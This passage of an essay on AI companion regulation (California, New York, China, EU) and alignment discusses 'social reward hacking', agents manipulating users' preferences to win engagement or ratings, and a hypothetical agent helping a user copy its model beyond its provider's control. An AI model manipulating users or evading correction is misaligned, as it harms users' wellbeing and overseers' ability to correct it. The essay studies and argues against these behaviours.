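| Dependence | No specific duty | No specific duty | Ban on inducing emotional dependence or addiction by excessive catering to users |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue | Attorney general | Regulators and app stores |

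California has since gone further for children. SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026 and known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, amends the section of SB 243 that contains most of these duties and adds a chapter on children's safety, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the bills signed that day include limits on chatbot sessions. Laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027. They focus on suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation, and for minors also cover manipulative tactics such as simulated abandonment, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

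The EU has no separate law on AI companions, but its AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. Companies that break the Act's ban on harmful manipulation can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not require break reminders and has no rule against dependence as such. EU data protection law gives people rights to see, export and delete their data, and Italy used this law to fine the maker of Replika.

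China's rules cover more of what a persistent agent should do than the American laws do. Providers must let people leave when they ask to, and may not prolong the conversation to stop them. Providers must also announce in advance, if they can, that a service is closing, let people copy and delete their chat histories, and get separate consent before training models on sensitive personal data from conversations. Some duties could backfire. A provider that learns of a threat to someone's life has to tell their emergency contact, but if Ruth had named Tom when she signed up, the provider would alert the man she was afraid of.

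### How enforcement works

Under SB 243, a person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs. Colin couldn't sue, because the law doesn't give companies any duty regarding dependence. From July 2027, companies must also report how many times they referred users to crisis services. A rise in that number could mean that more people were in distress or that the company had become better at noticing it.

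New Yorkers can't sue under their state's AI companion law. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* says the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. China's largest fine is 200,000 yuan, roughly two days of New York's maximum penalty, but its regulators can also order a service to stop, which is a stronger measure. They require a safety assessment before launch, after major changes, and when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check the assessment before listing the product.

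The threat worked quickly. Just Security reports that Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest AI apps, shut down their customised personas on the day the rules took effect, after ten days' notice. Some users had modelled theirs on dead relatives. ByteDance, which makes Doubao, directed its users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which is built around chatting to personas. Smaller services carried on. The rules were meant to protect people from dependence, but some users who depended on their companions lost them abruptly, and others could easily switch to the same kind of product.

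The assessment covers usage time, crisis procedures and complaints, but Just Security notes that it doesn't score emotional dependence as a separate category. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the rules for unclear definitions and for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups. They would also consider people's mental state. The rules give special protection to the young and the old, so Walter, who is 81, would get it but Nadia would not.

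### Companion apps and single sessions

Shi and colleagues argue that laws such as SB 243 focus on companion apps and isolated interactions, whereas people often come to confide in general-purpose systems over months. They are partly right about the focus on apps, but SB 243 exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, so a general assistant that can also sustain a relationship may well count as a companion. Shi and colleagues accept that the law's definition is reasonably broad, but want it to cover such systems explicitly.

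New York's exemption is wider. It covers systems used "primarily" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Helen's agent mostly handles email, groceries and payments, so it would probably be exempt even if she told it about her marriage every night. China's exemption for work assistants suits her case better because it stops applying once there is continuing emotional interaction, but the rules don't define when that begins. A law could avoid the problem by basing duties on what an agent does. For instance, any agent that remembers personal conversations would have to meet the same standards for crises, forgetting and saying goodbye.

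The criticism about isolated interactions is stronger. A man who talks to a companion for two hours and fifty minutes every evening would spend more than 1,000 hours a year with it without triggering a three-hour reminder. Under China's two-hour rule, he would get a reminder every evening, but the message would be the same on the first evening and the three-hundredth. China also requires a warning when a provider detects a tendency towards dependence. This is the only duty in the table above that depends on a person's pattern of use, and the provider decides what counts as a tendency towards dependence.

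### Whether reminders work

Two or three hours may be a sensible interval between reminders, but the laws give no evidence for either. Their reminders also serve different purposes. Most users of companions already know they are talking to an AI, so a notice saying so gives them no new information. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were talking to AI models, and many became attached anyway. The banner warning people about a sycophantic AI did little to reduce the AI's influence, but that experiment tested a different message in a single conversation, so it doesn't show whether a reminder to take a break would get someone to bed on time.

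A break reminder could help someone who has lost track of time, particularly a teenager at one in the morning. But people may learn to dismiss it, and a nightly message that nobody is really there could hurt Walter, who already knows that. OpenAI has also added reminders to long sessions, but its October 2025 results don't separate their effect from the new model's.

Whether reminders work would be relatively easy to test. Where the law lets companies decide whether and when to remind adults, a company could randomly assign adult users to get a reminder after one hour, after three hours or not at all. It would then compare how soon they stop, how they sleep and, after six months, how often they see other people. Regulators could require the trial and publish the results before they extend reminders to everyone. If people dismissed the message faster every week and talked for just as long,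 lawmakers would do better to focus on what the agent says when someone tries to leave.

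## How these requirements relate to general alignment goals

Developers determine much of how an agent responds to a goodbye when they train its model, long before any regulator tests it. They train mostly towards goals that apply to every AI system, from coding tools to companions. Alignment researchers work on setting and meeting these goals so that AI systems reliably do what they should.

Four alignment goals matter most here. An agent should be helpful, which means serving the purpose behind a request as well as its wording. It should be honest, which means not stating falsehoods or misleading people in other ways. It should avoid harming its user or anyone else. It should also be corrigible, meaning that the people responsible for it can correct it, change it or shut it down without resistance. If Helen asks her agent to pay the builder, it should pay the right invoice, tell her if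 the payment fails, keep her mother's prescriptions out of the message, and stop when she or the provider tells it to.

Colin has stopped seeing three old friends, even though his agent seems to meet all four goals. It talks with him about military history when he asks, gets the dates right, harms nobody on any particular evening, and would shut down if told to. Either the agent falls short of one of the goals in a way that can't be seen in a single evening, or the goals leave something out.

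### Socioaffective alignment

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual view of alignment leaves out the relationship between the person and the system. In that view, developers specify what people want, then use people's feedback to check whether the system provides it. Both steps assume that a person's wants are stable and independent of the system. But a persistent agent can influence both what someone wants from an evening and how they rate the agent afterwards, so the wants developers are trying to satisfy can change as the person uses the agent.

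Socioaffective alignment is the goal of having an AI system behave well within the social and psychological relationship it forms with its user. A relationship exists in this sense if the person perceives one, whether or not the system feels anything. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues expect that perception to strengthen as agents adapt to one person and take on more tasks, because the agent becomes harder to replace and each conversation builds on earlier ones.

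The aim is based on a psychological theory that people need competence, autonomy and relatedness. Each need is connected to a dilemma within one person's life.

| Need | Dilemma | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Competence: mastering things and being able to change one's circumstances | Should the agent serve what the person wants now, or challenge them for their later benefit? | Helen can leave every Portuguese letter to her agent or keep enough of the language to check one |
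| Autonomy: making choices that are authentically one's own | How can choices remain a person's own when the agent helps to shape their preferences? | Joan asked her agent to change her habits, but Peter never asked his to change his view of Anna |
| Relatedness: belonging and feeling connected | How should good AI companionship weigh against human relationships? | Walter's agent fills empty evenings, while Colin's replaced a dinner |

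The needs give developers more to look for than user satisfaction, but the theory gives no method for resolving conflicts between those needs. For example, when Peter cuts off his sister, he exercises his autonomy but loses some relatedness. The paper also presents an argument rather than an experiment, and it calls for studies of real people in everyday settings.

For developers, the most useful idea from Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues is "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, like an imaginary cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. In the social version, the system uses social cues to shape a person's preferences and perceptions in ways that bring longer conversations, more disclosures or better ratings but harm the person's long-term wellbeing. They think this may be most worrying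 when neither side intends it, because people can at least guard against a known swindler.

High ratings are evidence of social reward hacking only if the person is losing something in exchange. Walter's agent also gets long conversations and good ratings by being warm, and as far as anyone can tell, he is better off for it.

### How early ratings choose the wrong agent

Developers often train a language model on human ratings. People rate or compare its replies, and the developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model to produce replies the second scores highly. The raters usually judge a reply within minutes, before it has had any consequences.

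Suppose a company tests two agents for a year, and users rate each one out of ten every three months.

| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 26 |
| Agent B | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 27 |

A company that looks only at the first three months will choose A, which leads by two points, although B does better over the year. Even after nine months A leads by 21 to 19.5, so the company wouldn't see its mistake until the final quarter.

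The result also depends on how much weight the company gives to later months. If it counts each quarter 10% less than the one before, B still wins by 23.0 to 22.8, but at 15%, A wins by 21.4 to 21.2. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues ask how to discount a person's future wellbeing against their present wellbeing, and in this example a small change in the discount rate reverses the choice.

Users who cancel can also reverse the result. A's final rating of 5 might be the average when half its users give it a 7 and the other half give it a 3. If the dissatisfied half cancel before the last survey, the company will record a 7, and A's total will rise to 28.

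These figures are invented. In the month-long trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, the appeal of relationship-seeking models faded but had not disappeared by the last session, so it is uncertain how often the ranking of two agents would actually reverse.

Even a complete and fairly weighted total of a user's ratings can miss wellbeing. Suppose Colin's friends are away for the winter. With agent A, he has good company until they return, then goes back to their dinners, needs the agent less and rates it lower. With agent B, he enjoys the conversations more each month, stops going to the dinners, and by the end of the year looks forward to little besides the conversations. The total favours B, even though he lost his friends because of it. Falling ratings can mean that an agent has done its job, but the company would learn this only by also asking Colin about the rest of his life.

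### Part of alignment, an addition to it, or in conflict with it

If helpfulness is understood broadly, the long-term requirements are already part of alignment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's public description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, rejects "naive instruction-following" and asks the model to consider a person's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing, including their long-term flourishing. By that standard Colin's agent wasn't very helpful, because it served his wish for a quiet Thursday and ignored his wish to keep his friends. Other requirements also follow from alignment. An agent that claims to have forgotten a walnut allergy but still omits walnuts is being dishonest. An agent that pays October's invoice using a permission Helen meant for the kitchen is reading her words too literally to serve their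 purpose.

This view depends on the premise that alignment aims at a person's good, or at what they would want after proper thought, and that an agent can find out what that is. The premise is reasonable in the case of Helen's invoice. It is much weaker when the agent has changed the preferences it is supposed to serve, because what Peter would want after proper thought may depend on whether he starts from his old preferences or his new ones.

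Other people would keep alignment narrower and treat the requirements as an addition. An agent can obey every instruction and still harm its user, because instructions and rules usually concern one action at a time, while the harm may build up over two hundred evenings that were each fine. There is also a principled reason not to widen alignment to cover a person's whole life. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI wants models to follow a ranked set of instructions instead, because otherwise the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone. Someone persuaded by that argument may also object to an agent that has views on how its user should live.

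The premise here is that alignment covers only how a model responds to instructions. Whether it also covers the rest of the model's conduct depends partly on how alignment is defined, but some requirements fall outside it under any definition. A perfectly aligned model can't give Walter three months' notice that its maker is closing, or force a buyer of the company to honour his deletion request.

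Finally, the requirements may conflict with alignment, because an agent devoted to one person will sometimes have to choose between pleasing that person and being honest, or between that person's interests and someone else's. When Walter comes home from a week in hospital, he asks the agent whether it missed him. "Yes" would please him, but as far as anyone knows it would be false, and Askell and Carlsmith rule out even white lies. Ruth would be better informed if her agent remembered everything Tom said in the kitchen, but Tom would be worse off.

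The conflict with correction is less obvious. Nadia, who would fight to keep her agent's model, might ask the agent to help her copy it to a server that the provider can't reach. A devoted friend might agree. The agent should help her export her records and write a furious complaint, but it shouldn't help her put the model beyond correction.

An agent can meet these requirements without being loyal to the person against everyone else. All these conflicts depend on the premise that caring for someone over the long term means such loyalty. A district nurse can meet Manzini and colleagues' minimum standard for years without lying to a patient or hiding him from his doctor. Walter's agent can tell him truthfully that it doesn't miss people, then ask about the ward and tell him what happened in the Test match. Without that premise, the hard conflicts that remain are mostly between the requirements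 themselves, such as between forgetting what Tom said and noticing that the quarrels are getting worse.

The generous reading therefore best explains why the requirements matter, but it doesn't justify leaving them unwritten. Engineers post a bridge's weight limit even though they could derive it from the aim of not killing people. A developer told only to build something helpful would have no particular reason to test how an agent says goodbye to someone who has used it for two years.

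### The developer as a third party

The provider decided how warm Walter's agent would be, keeps what he says about his sister and charges him a subscription, though he thinks of his evenings as involving only himself and the agent. A doctor or a solicitor may have an employer too, but professional duties to the patient or client limit what the employer can demand.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules both put the provider above Walter. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks fixed rules from OpenAI first, then OpenAI's other instructions, then instructions from the developer who built the app, then the user's. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this ranking fundamentally unchanged. Anthropic uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, which are Anthropic itself, the businesses that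 build on its models, and users. It would call Tom a third party, because his interests count but his instructions don't, whereas Walter would see Anthropic as the third party.

The provider has a good reason for its position. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude, for now, to give human oversight priority even over its other ethical principles, because training is imperfect and a model could have harmful values that nobody has noticed. Nadia's agent, which endorsed her delusions, shows why somebody has to be able to intervene. But a company with enough authority to stop an agent from doing that might also have enough to make it keep her talking.

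Correction doesn't need that much authority. Askell and Carlsmith want a minimal form of oversight that doesn't require blind obedience, even to Anthropic. Under this form, the model must not undermine properly authorised people when they act as a check on it, for example when they tell it to stop. An agent can therefore accept every instruction from its provider to stop or take more care, and still refuse an instruction to make Walter feel guilty for going to bed. Restrictions can also work against users, as when a provider forbids its agent to mention a cheaper competitor, so users should be able to see the restrictions that affect them.

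Anthropic and OpenAI have both made promises about their own motives. Anthropic writes that commercial success is central to its mission, but that it doesn't want Claude to foster excessive engagement. OpenAI's essay on its approach, written before the October revision, describes commitments about how it trains models as well as how they behave. One is to aim for benefit to users, not for revenue or time on the service that does them no good. Outsiders can test whether a model pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye, but they can't see what a company rewarded in training. An auditor with access could ask which measures the company used to choose between versions of a model, and the promise would mean little if minutes per user was one of them.

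### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company uses the constitution in training and its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour, though the model may not always live up to it. OpenAI also says that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Both documents are therefore evidence of what the companies intend, and tests are needed to find out whether the models behave that way.

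In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude needn't teach someone who asks for a piece of code how to write it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the reliance isn't in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to for the value they get and not out of compulsion. They consider flattery and fostering isolation corrosive, and moralising disrespectful.

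This is close to the requirements for dependence and has the same weakness, because months of reliance can produce the endorsement that is supposed to justify it. Askell and Carlsmith also want people to leave conversations feeling better off. In the trials on loneliness, people often did feel better after a conversation, but there was no sign of a lasting benefit. The rest of the passage is clearly about more than mood, but a developer who wants something easy to measure could use that sentence alone.

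OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company now organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, while care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected. Reliance that weakens Helen's ability to check a prescription would count against agency, and care might extend to Colin's three friends. OpenAI has also kept an older commitment not to allow its models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy.

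Besides testing for emotional reliance, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to make ChatGPT better at recognising distress and guiding people towards real-world support, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). By OpenAI's count, this reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65–80%. An August 2026 update clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

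The October revision is most specific about memory. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) lists several rules that resemble requirements for a persistent agent. A model shouldn't use a memory merely because it has one. It should distinguish what a person said from what it inferred, and it shouldn't claim to have deleted or forgotten something unless it has confirmed that it did. If a user has mentioned being pregnant, the model mustn't reveal this in a message it drafts for her colleagues. An agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying one with changed bank details. If followed, these rules would have prevented problems for several of the people in earlier examples.

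Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character, and regrets that OpenAI dropped a section asking its model to love humanity. Both approaches are useful for an agent that someone lives with. Askell and Carlsmith themselves say that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and suit cases where errors are costly. Rules therefore suit payments, deletions and goodbyes. But nobody would have thought to write a rule about Colin's Thursdays, where an agent needs something more like a friend's judgement.

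### A request to be the only confidant

Irene separated from her husband in the spring. One night, after an argument with her oldest friend, she tells her AI agent that she is finished with people and will confide only in it from now on. She asks it to agree.

Under Anthropic's constitution, the agent should listen to her and take the row seriously. It should also be honest about what it can offer, so it can't promise that it will always be there or that nobody else could ever read what she writes. It can listen to whatever she wants to tell it without agreeing to be her only confidant. Asking what her friend said would show more concern for her other relationships than a speech about why friendship matters. Refusing to keep talking until she rings a helpline would be unkind.

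OpenAI's principles lead to much the same reply for different reasons. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that optimises for immediate approval and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". So the agent shouldn't simply say yes, or decide that Irene really wants her friend back and steer her towards that. It can mention something she may have overlooked, such as what would happen if the service closed, ask whether she would like to think about it after some sleep, and then leave the decision to her.

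Under KIberblick's memory rules, a model shouldn't treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. The agent therefore shouldn't record Irene as someone who has given up on friends. If the friend emails the following week to apologise, the agent should show Irene the email as it would any other.

Suppose Irene does mean it, and six months later she still confides only in the agent and says she is content. The constitution seems to give the agent a little more room to raise the subject unasked, because it treats her long-term wellbeing as part of helping her. OpenAI's model may help her reflect but must not treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Neither principle specifies how often to ask. Asking every few months, on dates she has agreed to, would respect her choice and give her a chance to change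 it. The agent should ask sooner if the facts change, and much sooner if it learns that a new partner told her to stop talking to her friends.

Walter doesn't need any of this. He never asked his agent to be his only confidant, and reminding him that other people exist would only hurt him.

### Training on how people's lives turn out

Early ratings can lead a company to choose the wrong agent, so it might instead reward an agent for how its users are doing months later. That would at least penalise the version of B that led Colin to lose his friends.

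Using long-term wellbeing to judge an agent's replies is difficult in practice. If Colin has 180 conversations in six months and the agent sends twenty replies in each, the company has only one wellbeing score for telling which of 3,600 replies were good. His score may also fall for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a worsening knee or his brother's death. A study with thousands of users and random assignment would average out much of this effect, but the company may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

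An agent rewarded for a person's future state has an incentive to manipulate that person. Suppose training rewards Colin's agent for lowering his loneliness score by June. The agent could do this by helping him ring his friends, but also by persuading him that he never needed them or by being especially charming just before he fills in the questionnaire.

A better measure of wellbeing would block some of these routes, but not all. Suppose Joan is considering a job in Lisbon. If she stays, she will almost certainly score 7 out of 10 for wellbeing next year. If she goes, she has an even chance of a 9 or a 4, which averages 6.5. An agent rewarded for her expected score gains half a point by talking her out of it, and could do so using only true facts about rents and homesickness. Joan might prefer the gamble, as people who move abroad often do. The agent would have the same incentive to steer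 her other risky choices, such as whom to marry or whether to learn to ride a motorbike.

Flattery from an agent trained on early ratings is fairly easy to recognise, but management would be harder to spot because it would look like concern. Parents and doctors also try to influence how people will be in a year, and we are usually grateful, but a doctor isn't present for every decision a patient makes, as an agent might be. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues want agents to support long-term growth, and they suggest rational persuasion as a means if the user seeks it. Joan asked for help with her walks but not with Lisbon, so only the walks meet that condition.

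Using long-term outcomes to judge agents would be safer than using them to reward agents. The company could randomly assign people to a few versions of the agent that differ in a known way, such as how warm they are, and compare the results after a year. Before the company adopts the best-scoring version, someone should read enough conversations to find out how it got its score. As in OpenAI's division of labour over humanity, the user's long-term wellbeing would be the company's goal, and the agent's job would be to follow standards that the long-term evidence supports. The protection is only partial, because a company that tried 200 versions and always kept the top scorer would be selecting for management almost as surely as if it had trained for it.

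Companies could also ask people to judge old advice once they know how it turned out. Owen can say much more about his agent's enthusiasm for the café after a year of trading than he could on the night. The agent might still influence his verdict, perhaps by blaming the landlord, so somebody else should ask him and show him the original conversation. Colin could also look back at the first Thursday he skipped, when his agent wished him a quiet night. If he and many others said they would have liked their agents to ask about their friends, the company could add that to its guidance on how agents should respond when someone cancels a dinner.
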